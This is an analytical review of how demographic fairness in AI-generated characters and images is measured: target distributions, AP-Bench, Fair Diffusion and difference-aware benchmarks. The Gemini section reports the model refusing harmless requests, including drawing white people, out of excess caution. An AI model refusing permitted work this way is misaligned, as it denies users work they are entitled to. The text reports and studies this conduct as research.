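
Wohlrapp and colleagues then retrained the reconstruction programs in two ways. Showing them each combination of groups equally often cut the median increase for sex from 24 to 11 per cent, and adding a penalty for unequal diagnostic errors cut it to 8 per cent. The penalty had little effect on X-ray quality but lowered pixel accuracy for MRI by 7 per cent. Since most of the inequality was already present in the diagnostic models, they recommend correcting those models first.

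## Choosing a demographic target when the prompt leaves the attribute open

A request for "a CEO in the United States" gives the system no source to reproduce and no real person to judge, and no single output is wrong. Fairness can therefore only concern the pattern across many outputs. To judge that pattern, someone has to choose a target distribution, the demographic mix that repeated outputs should have.

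Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem. They asked six recent language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to create a US chief executive 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77 to 100 per cent of the characters were women. Three possible targets are women's share of US chief executive jobs (33.0 per cent), their share of US residents (49.8 per cent) and an equal split between the sexes (50.0 per cent). Every model exceeded all three, by 27 to 67 percentage points depending on the model and the target. Someone who thinks invented characters need no target would see no excess.

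### Independence from the occupation

One way to assess such outputs is to bring back independence, applied to the occupation in the prompt. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, use a condition that amounts to this for a set of generated pictures:

P(firefighter | woman) = P(firefighter | man).

By Bayes' rule, this is the same as

P(woman | firefighter) = P(woman).

If the condition holds for every occupation, women make up the same share of firefighters, teachers and chief executives. Friedrich and colleagues treat an equal split as a consequence of their definition, but the condition doesn't set that share. An equal split follows only with the further premise that half of all the people in the pictures should be women.

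Independence rules out copying the workforce's gender balance, because women's share of jobs varies by occupation. Anyone who adopts it has decided that the pictures should not show this variation. Friedrich and colleagues also note that their definition requires attributes that people can define, measure and separate from one another. Their tests treat gender as binary because the available classifiers do.

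Their method steers the image generator Stable Diffusion one picture at a time. For each picture, the program chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to push the image towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. Without steering, the generator exaggerated the gender imbalance of its training pictures for 56 per cent of the 150 occupations tested, roughly matched it for 22 per cent and reduced it for 22 per cent. With steering, the typical share of women came within 4 percentage points of 50 per cent, both for occupations that had leaned female and for those that had leaned male. Some individual occupations were still unbalanced, and "dishwasher" was especially difficult because the word also names a machine.

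A weighted coin would produce any other mix, such as 70 to 30. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that users could match the proportions in their country's workforce, or temporarily over-represent a group to draw attention to discrimination. They say they favour no particular proportion.

### From a statistic to a standard

Zheng and colleagues ask what could justify a particular demographic proportion. A census or labour survey describes a population, but it doesn't show that invented characters should resemble that population. That requires a further argument, which they divide into four commitments.

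| Commitment | What the evaluator has to decide | Choice made by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Object, use and unit | What the shares are shares of, and why they matter | Main characters in repeated outputs about the present-day world |
| Admissible prior | Whose representation counts, and on what grounds | People who live in the place named |
| Allocation | How much weight each of those people gets | The same weight for everyone |
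| Operationalization | Which data and categories to use | Official statistics and surveys of residents |

"Prior" here means a population proposed as a reference, not the distribution that a reconstruction program assumes about its sources.

These choices lead to a number in one step. If a country has N residents, of whom C belong to some group, and each resident has weight w, the group's share of the target is

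wC / wN = C / N.

The formula for the resident target does not include the role, so the target is the same for chief executives and cleaners. The resident target is therefore a form of independence that also specifies the demographic share, which independence alone leaves open.

Zheng and colleagues say that judging a model's fairness by its distance from this target requires two more premises, which they call bridges. Premise A is that unfairness in the mix of characters consists of the distance between the model's long-run output and the best-justified target. Premise B is that the measured distance estimates that quantity well enough. Accepting Premise B means accepting a small sample of outputs in place of the long-run mix, official data in place of the public that the stories represent, and the few targets considered so far in place of every target that someone might defend. Collecting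 more outputs addresses only the first of these substitutions.

Premise A is also open to dispute. Suppose two models produce the same mix of religions among characters whose religion they mention, but one mentions religion in every story and the other in one story out of ten. Under Premise A, the two models are equally fair, although religious minorities are far more visible in the first model's stories.

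### Residents or the workforce

Zheng and colleagues argue against using the workforce as the target because the share of women among chief executives reflects schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination, and does not show how much each contributed. A model required to match that share has to reproduce their combined effect. Better measurement would not help, because the problem is using the share as a standard. A story can also describe a chief executive's work accurately whatever the character's sex.

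Zheng and colleagues start from the premise that when a story is set in a named place, it matters whether the people who live there can appear in it. Residents count as part of the public whether or not they hold a particular job, so anyone who treats an identity found among them as out of place in a role should give a reason.

A defender of the workforce target can reply that the prompt names a role as plainly as it names a place. "A CEO in the United States" narrows the world's population to Americans and then to chief executives, and the resident target ignores the second step. Zheng and colleagues concede that the prompt's wording does not settle the matter and that they adopt their reading as a premise. They also concede that the resident population has a political history, since borders, migration and census practice shape it. But they argue that the workforce figure differs because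 it comes from competition for the role itself. Using it therefore allows past exclusion from a job to limit who appears in stories about that job.

This is a good reason to prefer residents for fiction, but a weaker one when people use the outputs as information about the world. A researcher who generates 1,000 imaginary executives to test a survey needs them to resemble real executives, and a half-female sample would give wrong results. A lesson on who runs American companies would be misleading if its pictures showed women in half of the top jobs. Zheng and colleagues accept the workforce target when the declared purpose is to simulate a workforce or reconstruct the past.

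The resident target also has a drawback, because it counts children and retired people. This makes little difference for sex, but it could matter for ethnicity or religion in a country where these differ between young and old people. A target based on qualified adults would avoid the problem, but qualifications again depend on schooling and opportunity.

The choice between the two targets therefore depends mainly on purpose, and the same short prompt can serve either one. An evaluator could state whichever purpose makes a favoured model look good. Zheng and colleagues admit that their framework cannot prevent this, though publishing the purpose lets others object.

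Models can also generate workers whose demographics differ from those of the real workforce in ways that serve neither purpose. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 1.5 million invented workers in 41 US occupations with labour statistics, which it treats as "a descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal". The four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, mostly gave each occupation a single dominant gender, much like the program that returned a dog for every blurred animal.

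For race, on average, white workers fell 31 percentage points short of their real share and Black workers 9 points short, while Hispanic workers were 17 points over and Asian workers 12 points over. Nearly all of the housekeepers were Hispanic. A model can thus under-represent the majority overall and still reproduce a stereotype about the jobs a minority holds.

### Equal shares, minimum shares and corrections

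Under a proportional target, a model rarely depicts members of small groups. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders make up 0.19 per cent of US residents in the census figures that Zheng and colleagues use. A model that matched this share exactly would have a 94 per cent chance of producing no character from this group in 30 attempts.

Equal shares solve this problem and require no population data. If being seen matters to every group, it makes some sense not to tie a group's visibility to its size. But the census figures have eight racial and ethnic categories, so each would get 12.5 per cent of the characters. Pacific Islanders would appear about 66 times as often as they would in proportion to their population, and the white share would fall from 57.8 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

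Equal shares also depend on how finely the population is divided, as with the breeds of cat in image reconstruction. The US survey of sexual orientation has four categories, three of which are not straight, so equal shares would make 75 per cent of American characters gay, lesbian, bisexual or of another orientation. The Canadian source has three categories, because it combines bisexual with pansexual and has no "other", so the figure for Canadian characters would be 67 per cent. The difference comes entirely from how the two sources define their categories. If each person is weighted equally instead, splitting a category leaves its combined share unchanged.

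A guaranteed minimum is more moderate. It protects small groups from disappearing and can otherwise leave the proportions close to those of the population. Zheng and colleagues object that a minimum does not fully define a target, because it does not specify which groups' shares should shrink to make room. Suppose that each of the eight US categories must have at least 5 per cent. Four of them fall below that level, and their combined share would rise from 5.5 to 20 per cent. If the other four shrink in proportion, the white share falls to 48.9 per cent and the Black share falls from 12.1 to 10.2, so a rule meant to help minorities makes one of them less visible. If only the white share shrinks, it falls to 43.3 per cent and the Black share stays the same.

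Other targets aim to correct past exclusion. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which role models who defy a stereotype increased people's motivation and confidence, so drawing more women as engineers might do some good even if few engineers are women. To turn this aim into a number, an evaluator could give each member of an excluded group extra weight w. If the group's share of the population is p, its share of the target becomes

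wp / (wp + 1 − p).

A group that makes up 10 per cent of the population would get 25 per cent of the characters with a weight of 3, and 30 per cent with a weight of about 3.9. It is hard to defend one weight over another. Evidence of exclusion may justify some increase without showing how large it should be. The evaluator also has to decide which groups qualify, since a group's size does not determine whether it is disadvantaged.

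The model that depicted 77 per cent of chief executives as women behaved as if each female resident counted 3.4 times as much as each male resident. No finite weight would produce 100 per cent women. The shares also don't show whether the developers intended a correction, because an accidental tilt towards women could produce the same numbers.

An evaluator could also set no target and report only how varied the outputs are. Counting the groups that appear, or measuring how evenly the outputs are spread across them, would reveal a generator that draws the same kind of person every time. But these measures do not show how much variety is enough. An evaluator who prefers the greatest possible spread is again using equal shares as the target.

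### Letting the user decide

In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) let the user choose the target, because the user usually knows whether a picture is for a story, an advertisement or a simulation. The target can be equal shares, the mix in a real population or proportions the user sets. If the user wants real proportions, the system looks them up with a language model and reports the model's sources and confidence. For every target, the system writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures among these prompts. If a group makes up 30 per cent of the target and the user wants 50 pictures, 15 come from the prompt that names that group.

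Nizam and Davis tested this on 30 occupations with Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion. Without intervention, fewer than 2 per cent of the people it generated in high-status jobs had one of the two darkest of six skin types. Under the equal target, this rose to 30 per cent. They measured overall error by grouping skin into light, medium and dark and summing the squared differences between each group's share and one third. The average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030. Fair Diffusion reduced it to 0.086, but did worse than no intervention in low-status jobs, where the generator already over-represented darker skin.

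For occupations, the prompts named racial or ethnic groups, but the test measured skin tone. Equal numbers of white, Black and Asian people may not divide evenly into three bands of skin tone, so the score depends partly on which groups the language model listed. Nizam and Davis acknowledge this mismatch and that the language model may supply wrong statistics.

Users who can set the demographic target can also set it for bad purposes. In a stress test with a target of 80 per cent Black people, 86 per cent of the pictures showed the darkest skin type, so a user could presumably exclude a group just as easily. Neither the excluded group nor the audience for the pictures would have a say in the target. Nizam and Davis recognise this risk and claim only to make the choice visible.

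Most users will probably never choose a demographic target, so whoever sets the default will decide for them. For "a person suspected of a crime", Nizam and Davis make a sensible judgement on the user's behalf. They reject arrest records as a target because those records reflect how police operate, and instead give each of the six skin types an equal share.

### Measuring distance from a target

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark, AP-Bench, to measure how far models' outputs are from the resident target and how much the choice of target matters. Six models wrote about doctors, nurses, engineers, teachers, chief executives and cleaners in 12 places, from Brazil to New Zealand. With two formats, two kinds of prompt and 30 repetitions of each combination, the models produced 51,840 outputs.

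The benchmark measures distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let q be the mix in the outputs, P the target and M the average of the two. Then

JSD(q, P) = ½ KL(q ‖ M) + ½ KL(P ‖ M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated here with logarithms to base 2. The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no group in common.

Suppose that every chief executive is a woman and the target is half women. The average M is then 75 per cent women and 25 per cent men. The two parts are

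KL(q ‖ M) = log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415,

KL(P ‖ M) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208,

and half their sum is 0.31. The same calculation gives these scores for the lowest and highest shares of women among the chief executives.

| Women among the outputs | Workforce target (33.0%) | Resident target (49.8%) | Equal target (50.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

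For sex, matching the resident population and requiring equal shares are practically the same standard. The two standards differ much more for attributes on which one group is a large majority. The next table gives the range across the six models for the three attributes in AP-Bench's main score. The last column gives the average size of the change, up or down, in the score for each combination of place, role and format.

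| Attribute | Divergence from the resident target | Average change with equal shares as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 0.38–0.60 | 0.14–0.22 |
| Religion | 0.23–0.34 | 0.29–0.41 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.78–0.93 | 0.41–0.49 |
| All three | 0.508–0.606 | 0.279–0.355 |

Chance cannot explain these distances. A model that matched the resident target exactly would score about 0.03, because small samples never match perfectly.

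The scores for sexual orientation are very high. Because the divergence can never exceed the total variation distance, a high score limits how much the outputs and the target can overlap. At these scores, on average, at most about 22 per cent of GPT-5.6's characters and 7 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's were straight. In the six places with usable data, surveys put the share of people who are straight between 94 and 98 per cent.

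But these results do not show what a user gets from a simple request. Models rarely mention race, religion or sexual orientation unless asked, so the main scores come from prompts that told them to state all three, plus gender, without saying which values to choose. An instruction to state a character's orientation may itself suggest that the orientation should be unusual. In a separate experiment with nurses, engineers and chief executives in four places, Gemini 3.5 Flash made 79 per cent of characters women when the prompt mentioned no attributes, 48 per cent when it asked for gender alone and 67 per cent when it asked for all four attributes. The corresponding shares for Qwen3.7-Max were 57, 79 and 86 per cent. Asking for gender alone brought Gemini close to the resident target but moved Qwen away from it.

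Replacing the resident target with equal shares lowered each model's overall score by only 0.04 to 0.07, far less than the typical change in the table, because increases in some places offset decreases in others. The choice of target can still matter a lot in a single country. About 95 per cent of Egypt's residents are Muslim, so a model that made almost every Egyptian character Muslim would do well against the resident target. The equal target, with seven religious categories, would allow only one Muslim character in seven. Zheng and colleagues also tried three cut-offs for an acceptable divergence. Depending on the model and the cut-off, 13 to 40 per cent of results changed from acceptable to unacceptable or the reverse.

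The ranking of the models hardly changed with the target. Gemini was closest to both, and only the bottom two, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max, swapped places. AP-Bench is therefore better evidence of which models are further from either target than of how unfair any model is.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the gender of characters in American stories with that of the workforce, using prompts that mentioned no attributes. The average divergence was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than with residents, but the scores for individual roles changed by 0.14 to 0.17 on average. Stories in which all the nurses are women nearly match the workforce, while stories in which all the engineers are women diverge from it more than they do from residents.

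### The right shares with the wrong portrayal

A model can change how many women appear in its stories without changing which jobs it associates with women. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten language models write stories about people in 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women were at least 80 per cent of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men in 5. But the ranking of occupations by their share of female characters followed people's stereotypes more closely than it followed the actual workforce. This was true of every model, though the difference was small for GPT-4o.

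Chen and colleagues suspect that training models to be less biased led them to write more women in general. As evidence, they point to GPT-2 XL, an older model without that training, which gave 82 per cent of its stories a male main character. GPT-2 XL differs from the newer models in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

Van der Linden and colleagues have a useful way of separating the two effects. They compare a group's share of each occupation in the outputs with its share in the workforce, using odds instead of percentages. A shift raises or lowers the group's share in every occupation. A slope above 1 exaggerates the differences between occupations. With a slope of 2 and no shift, an evenly split job stays even, but a job with 80 per cent women (odds of 4 to 1) rises to 94 per cent (16 to 1) in the outputs, and one with 20 per cent drops to 6 per cent. Copying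 the workforce means no shift and a slope of 1, while independence means a slope of 0. A developer who adds women in every occupation changes the shift but may leave the slope unchanged.

A check on each occupation separately would catch this, but it would miss stereotypes within an occupation. Suppose half of the chief executives in a set of stories are women, but every man founded his company and every woman inherited hers. The divergence from an equal target would be zero. A model could also match the population's shares of women and of Black people while making every Black chief executive a man. AP-Bench does not test combinations of gender and race, and van der Linden and colleagues could not, because the labour statistics they used do not report them. They cite earlier findings that language models tend to describe women by their relationships or appearance and men as leaders. A model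 that matched its target proportions exactly could still do this.

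## When facts or instructions call for treating groups differently

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers. Gizmodo (2024) reported that people were also angry about its Black Vikings and its apparent refusal to draw white people. Google had released the picture tool about three weeks earlier. On 22 February it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

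The next day Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which explains the soldiers. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests, and this excess caution may explain the refusals.

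### One rule for every prompt

A prompt for an image of a football player leaves the person's race open. When the prompt asks for a soldier in Hitler's army, the historical record determines race, much as the source photograph does when a system reconstructs an image.

Raghavan did not describe the tuning in detail, but a rule that gave white people the same share of the pictures for every prompt would be subject to Zhao and Gordon's bound on independence. The rule has to depend on the prompt because nearly all Wehrmacht soldiers were white and almost no samurai were, so any fixed share that reduced errors in pictures of soldiers would increase errors in pictures of samurai.

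For many historical prompts, an accurate picture shows a mixture of groups. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore compare generated pictures with the groups that actually took part in an event. They tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion because Google had switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

To build the test, the researchers used GPT-4o to suggest historical events and types of participant, then to label which races or sexes had been involved, based on passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 of the 756 cases and judged about 93 per cent of those labels correct. The researchers requested each picture first without and then with an instruction to show diverse groups, and used the FairFace classifier to label the faces.

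One measure is the number of racial categories, out of seven, for which the picture and the record agree on whether the group was present. Without a diversity instruction, DALL-E 3's pictures agreed with the record on 4.5 categories on average. With either of two diversity instructions, they agreed on about 4.0. The pictures made without an instruction already showed 1.3 more groups than the record did, and the instructions raised this excess to 2.0 or more.

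FairFace's mistakes probably inflate these figures, because mislabeling one face in a crowd of white people adds a group that isn't there. The change after the instruction is therefore better evidence than the starting level. The gender results are even less reliable, because the paper gives DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion identical scores on all four measures under one instruction, which looks like a copying error.

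The instructions made DALL-E 3's pictures more racially diverse in 55 per cent of cases. Accuracy fell in about two thirds of those cases but not in the rest.

Wan and colleagues then had a language model look up the participants on Wikipedia and add the facts to the prompt. Agreement on race rose to 4.8 or 4.9 categories, better than with no diversity instruction. Asking the language model only to think step by step worked less well. It could infer that only men had taken part in an event and then propose changing that. However, the test favours the Wikipedia method, because that method used the same search procedure that had produced the correct answers.

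### Later tests of image models

Gemini's mistake was uncommon among the image models tested in 2025. In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 prompts and generated 100 pictures for each. Twenty prompts left sex and race open, 20 fixed the sex and 20 fixed the race. Nearly all the models rarely added people whom the prompt ruled out, but most showed too little variety when the prompt was open. Adobe's Firefly showed the opposite pattern.

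They also tried several ways of adding variety to Stable Diffusion 3.5. The best method used the language model Llama 3 to judge which sexes and origins fit the prompt, then added them to the prompt. This did better on both kinds of error than steering every picture at random. *FairImagen* (2025) likewise reports that its method kept historically male figures male where a simpler prompt-based method added women.

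The test has only sixty prompts, and some of the labels are doubtful. It classes "olympic medal winner" as a prompt that fixes a person's race. It also treats the president of the United States as male because no woman has held the office. That is right for a picture of a past president, but it would be a strange rule for the cover of a novel set in 2050.

Image models also get history wrong without any diversity instruction. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) used three models to generate 30,000 pictures of people doing ordinary things, such as farming or listening to music, in ten periods since the seventeenth century. They compared the pictures with GPT-4o's estimates of who would plausibly have done each activity. FLUX.1 showed too many men, even for cooking, where GPT-4o expected mostly women until the twentieth century. All three models tended to show too many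 white people.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić stress that the estimates are not historical records. The prompts also name a period but no place, and the plausible mix of cooks in 1650 depends heavily on where the kitchen was. Even so, these results suggest that a developer could not get accurate history just by removing diversity instructions.

### Facts, values and associations

Language models can make the same mistake in text. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, asked Gemini to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China without relying on stereotypes, and it proposed Benedict Cumberbatch. Claude told them that the US military's fitness standards were the same for men and women, which they report was wrong at the time. They use the term difference awareness for the ability to treat groups differently where the situation calls for it.

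What counts as a correct answer depends on the kind of question. Descriptive questions are about facts, for example whether Catholics or Protestants had the better case for asylum from persecution in Mexico in 2014. Normative questions depend on values, for example who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume contest with a cash prize. Correlation questions test associations but don't specify whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. For example, a tester might ask a model to complete "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as" and compare the jobs.

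Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and report that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group membership. That figure seems slightly too high, because their list divides the 37 benchmarks into 40 parts, and 32 is the number of parts on which a model could do this. Counting each benchmark once gives 30 of 37, which still supports their point.

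They then built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In every benchmark, half the questions call for a distinction between two groups and half call for none.

| Benchmark | Kind | When the groups should get different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | A religion's share of the population differs between two countries |
| Occupation | Descriptive | A job over-represents one group |
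| Law | Descriptive | US law allows or requires different treatment |
| Asylum | Descriptive | A government severely restricts one religious group |
| Harmful assumptions | Normative | An assumption about one person matches a stereotype |
| Harmful statements | Normative | An insult is aimed at a marginalised group |
| Affirmative action | Normative | A well-paid job under-represents a minority |
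| Cultural appropriation | Normative | An outsider would profit from another group's culture |

The totals include reworded versions of the same situations. The legal benchmark has 66 distinct situations of each kind, and the researchers reworded each one about 15 times.

### Two scores from one table

Suppose that a model answers 200 questions, and that Group 1 is the correct answer whenever a distinction is needed.

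| Question calls for | Answers "Group 1" | Answers "Group 2" | Answers "no difference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distinction | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Equal treatment | 15 | 15 | 70 |

DiffAware is the share of the questions calling for a distinction that the model gets right:

60 / (60 + 10 + 30) = 0.60.

CtxtAware measures whether the model draws distinctions only where it should. It divides the same 60 correct answers by themselves plus all the distinctions drawn on questions that call for equal treatment:

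60 / (60 + 15 + 15) = 0.67.

Guessing gives about one third on both scores. A model can easily do well on one without doing well on the other. A model that always names a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, gets a perfect DiffAware and a CtxtAware of 0.5. A model that answers "no difference" 199 times and correctly names a group once gets a perfect CtxtAware and a DiffAware of 0.01. CtxtAware also leaves out the ten answers that named the wrong group.

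Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude families in late 2024. GPT-4o and the smaller Gemma 2 model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular older benchmarks, but rarely reached 0.75 on the new scores. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

The researchers also added four published "debiasing" prompts to the questions, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. In tests on three of the larger models, these prompts lowered DiffAware on nearly every benchmark. The drop on normative questions is hard to count as a failure, because one of the prompts tells the model to answer as if someone had removed all protected characteristics from the question, and a model that then treats the groups alike is following instructions. The drop on descriptive questions is more serious, because some models correctly stated that women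 were over-represented in an occupation and then denied it when told to be fair.

The exact scores deserve little weight. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave these questions to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They changed only the layout of the answer choices and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. For a typical model and benchmark, these changes explained 90 per cent of the variation in DiffAware between runs. The variation could still be small in absolute terms, but on the harmful-statements benchmark it was enough to change the models' ranking drastically.

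### Ability or habit

A low DiffAware score might mean that a model cannot recognise relevant differences, or that it can but doesn't. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can recognise these differences, but replace the hard question of which ones matter and what follows from them with the easier rule of treating everyone the same.

Their remedy has two stages. The model first reads the philosopher John Rawls's two principles of justice and labels the question "liberty", meaning equal treatment, or "difference". It then answers the question with that label in view. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten models and the four normative benchmarks, comparing it with direct answers, requests to remove bias, the two principles alone, and a pair of worked examples. The two-stage method had the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations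 of model and benchmark, including all ten for affirmative action.

The result looks much weaker when the questions calling for equal treatment are included, based on averages over the ten models calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | DiffAware, direct | DiffAware, two-stage | All questions right, direct | All questions right, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% |
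| Harmful statements | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% |
| Affirmative action | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 65% | 64% |

On affirmative action, the method produced no overall gain. DiffAware improved, so correct answers to the questions calling for equal treatment must have fallen from about 53 to 25 per cent to offset it. Qwen2.5-14B labelled every affirmative-action question "difference". It then named a group on 87 per cent of the questions that called for equal treatment, the same rate at which it named the correct group on the others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and say the shortcut moved to the first stage.

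The method produced more correct answers about harmful statements, but the first stage accounts for little of the improvement. When the researchers replaced every label with the wrong one, the models still got 70 per cent of these questions right, compared with 73 per cent when every label was right. Labels mattered far more for affirmative action, where the models got 77 per cent right with correct labels, 55 per cent with their own and 38 per cent with wrong ones. These models can apply a judgement about whether groups should be treated differently if someone supplies it, but they are bad at making it themselves.

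Zhang and colleagues also looked for evidence inside seven open models. They gave each model the same question with each label in turn and recorded which neurons reacted most strongly. They then switched off the 100 neurons in each layer most associated with the correct label. On affirmative action, accuracy fell by 14.2 percentage points on questions that required a distinction and by 20.4 points on those that required equal treatment. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered accuracy by only 1.4 and 0.4 points.

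These neurons clearly affect the answers. But the researchers chose them by how they reacted to a label, so switching them off may only stop the model from using the label. The argument that equal treatment is the default is based on other measurements. The neurons linked to equal treatment form a smaller group, and in six of the seven models they were more active than the other group on over 70 per cent of questions answered directly.

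The answers do not always fit that account. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the affirmative-action questions directly, it usually named a group, so it was right on 87 per cent of the questions calling for a distinction but only about 15 per cent of those calling for equal treatment.

### Values in the answer key

One of the affirmative-action questions is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans, white Americans or neither as management analysts. The answer key lists Black Americans as correct. Under the key's rule, a minority should get extra help if the job pays more than 1.25 times the median wage and the minority's share of workers in that job is less than three quarters of its share of the whole workforce. Someone who opposes affirmative action on principle would answer "neither" every time and get a DiffAware of zero.

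Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the questions assume affirmative action is needed to correct past discrimination. They say people can use the benchmark to learn about a model without sharing this view, and they advise against averaging the eight scores. This is a reasonable defence of the benchmark as a measurement, but treating a higher score as greater fairness requires a separate argument for affirmative action.

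The questions also allow shortcuts. All the jobs that call for extra help are well paid, all those that don't are poorly paid, and the group to be helped is always a marginalised one. A model could get full marks by naming the marginalised group for every well-paid job, without knowing who works in it. In the harmful-statements benchmark, the questions that call for a distinction contain offensive remarks, while the others contain harmless sentences from a different collection. A model only has to detect whether anything is offensive, which may be why wrong labels had so little effect there.

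One cultural question is whether a conference should pay a Hindu or an equally experienced Christian to talk about the religious side of yoga. The correct choice in the answer key is the Hindu. An organiser who followed the key would be choosing a paid speaker by religion, which is in tension with the general ban on religious discrimination that the legal benchmark starts from.

Descriptive questions are less contested but still involve choices. The asylum benchmark counts a religious group as having a reasonable claim if its government severely restricts it in at least two of 36 listed ways. The researchers chose this threshold, which differs from the legal test for persecution. The answers to the legal questions describe US law at the end of 2024, so a model could later be marked wrong for an answer that correctly reflects a change in the law.

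### From differences to stereotypes

A true statement about a group can lead to an unfair judgement about one of its members. For example, if women are over-represented among social workers, a model should say so when asked, but if it suggests social work to a woman because she is a woman, it is using that fact as a stereotype. Wang and colleagues warn that drawing distinctions in the wrong place can make group differences seem fixed and legitimate.

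Their own experiments partly support this worry. They wrote three prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences between groups. DiffAware rose on the normative questions, but CtxtAware generally fell because the models also drew distinctions where none were needed. The two-stage method had the same effect on affirmative action. A developer who trained a model to raise DiffAware alone would probably get one that distinguishes between groups whether or not the difference is relevant.

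### The case for ignoring group membership

Supporters of equal treatment can accept that a model should report history, law and statistics accurately, including facts about groups, so they need not defend Gemini's images of soldiers. Their claim is that when a model helps decide who gets a job or a loan, or whom to suspect, it should give the same answer whatever the person's race or sex.

The most basic reason is that people are entitled to be judged on their own record. Applicants do not choose their race and are not responsible for the average record of everyone who shares it. This applies to favourable treatment too, since a place given to one applicant because of race is lost to another who may have had no part in past discrimination.

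There is also reason to distrust exceptions, because a rule that allows "relevant" distinctions gives power to whoever decides what is relevant, and disadvantaged groups have rarely been the ones deciding. Employers who refused to hire women, for example, usually said that the difference between the sexes was relevant to the job rather than calling their refusal prejudice. A language model makes this problem worse by repeating one mistaken exception in millions of conversations.

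Equal treatment is also easy to check, because an auditor can change the name or race in a question and see whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues mention this convenience as one reason researchers have relied too much on equal treatment, but it helps outsiders who don't trust the developer. To audit a rule like "treat groups differently when appropriate", people would first have to agree on what is appropriate.

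A neutral rule can also handle many of the cases that call for treating groups differently. A shop that bans hats may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. The exception can cover anyone whose religion requires a head covering, so the model needs to know whether the person has that religious duty, not which group they belong to. Tang and colleagues include a similar condition in their definition of fairness, which forbids different treatment only where identity is irrelevant to the interaction.

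If past discrimination has left one group with worse schools, less wealth and thinner medical records, treating everyone identically can preserve the gap. Wang and colleagues cite research in which clinical algorithms that took account of race were better at correcting for racial disparities. They also cite the argument that people who ignore past discrimination find it easier to blame present gaps on innate differences. These are good reasons to make exceptions in particular fields where there is evidence that they help, but weak reasons to let a chatbot improvise them, because the tested models were bad at judging when to make exceptions.

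### Who should decide

For factual questions, the developer can have the model consult a record, so nobody should have to decide which groups differ. Wang and colleagues suggest retrieving documents for this purpose, and the Wikipedia experiment with DALL-E 3 shows that retrieval can help. When date and place matter, as they do for fitness standards and the draft, the answer should state them.

Decisions about real people are different, because someone is already accountable for them. Legislatures and courts set the limits on when an employer or a hospital may consider race or sex. Within those limits, the employer or hospital should choose a policy, explain it and answer to the people affected. The model should apply that policy and not add one of its own. Wang and colleagues suggest Rawls's difference principle as a guide, which allows inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit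 to the least advantaged. Rawls wrote it for the basic institutions of a society, so it may help a legislature more than a chatbot answering one manager.

In fiction and illustration, the user has the best claim to decide how characters look. Someone who wants a historically accurate Viking should get one, and someone designing a poster for a play with a Black George Washington should be able to ask for that.

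When neither the facts, the law nor the user settles whether to treat groups differently, equal treatment is the safer default for judgements about individuals, because outsiders can test it and the evidence so far suggests that models handle exceptions poorly. On contested policy questions, such as affirmative action, a model can set out the main positions and relevant statistics without choosing a side. The developer has to write these defaults and should publish them, along with the exceptions, early enough for the affected groups to object before release.
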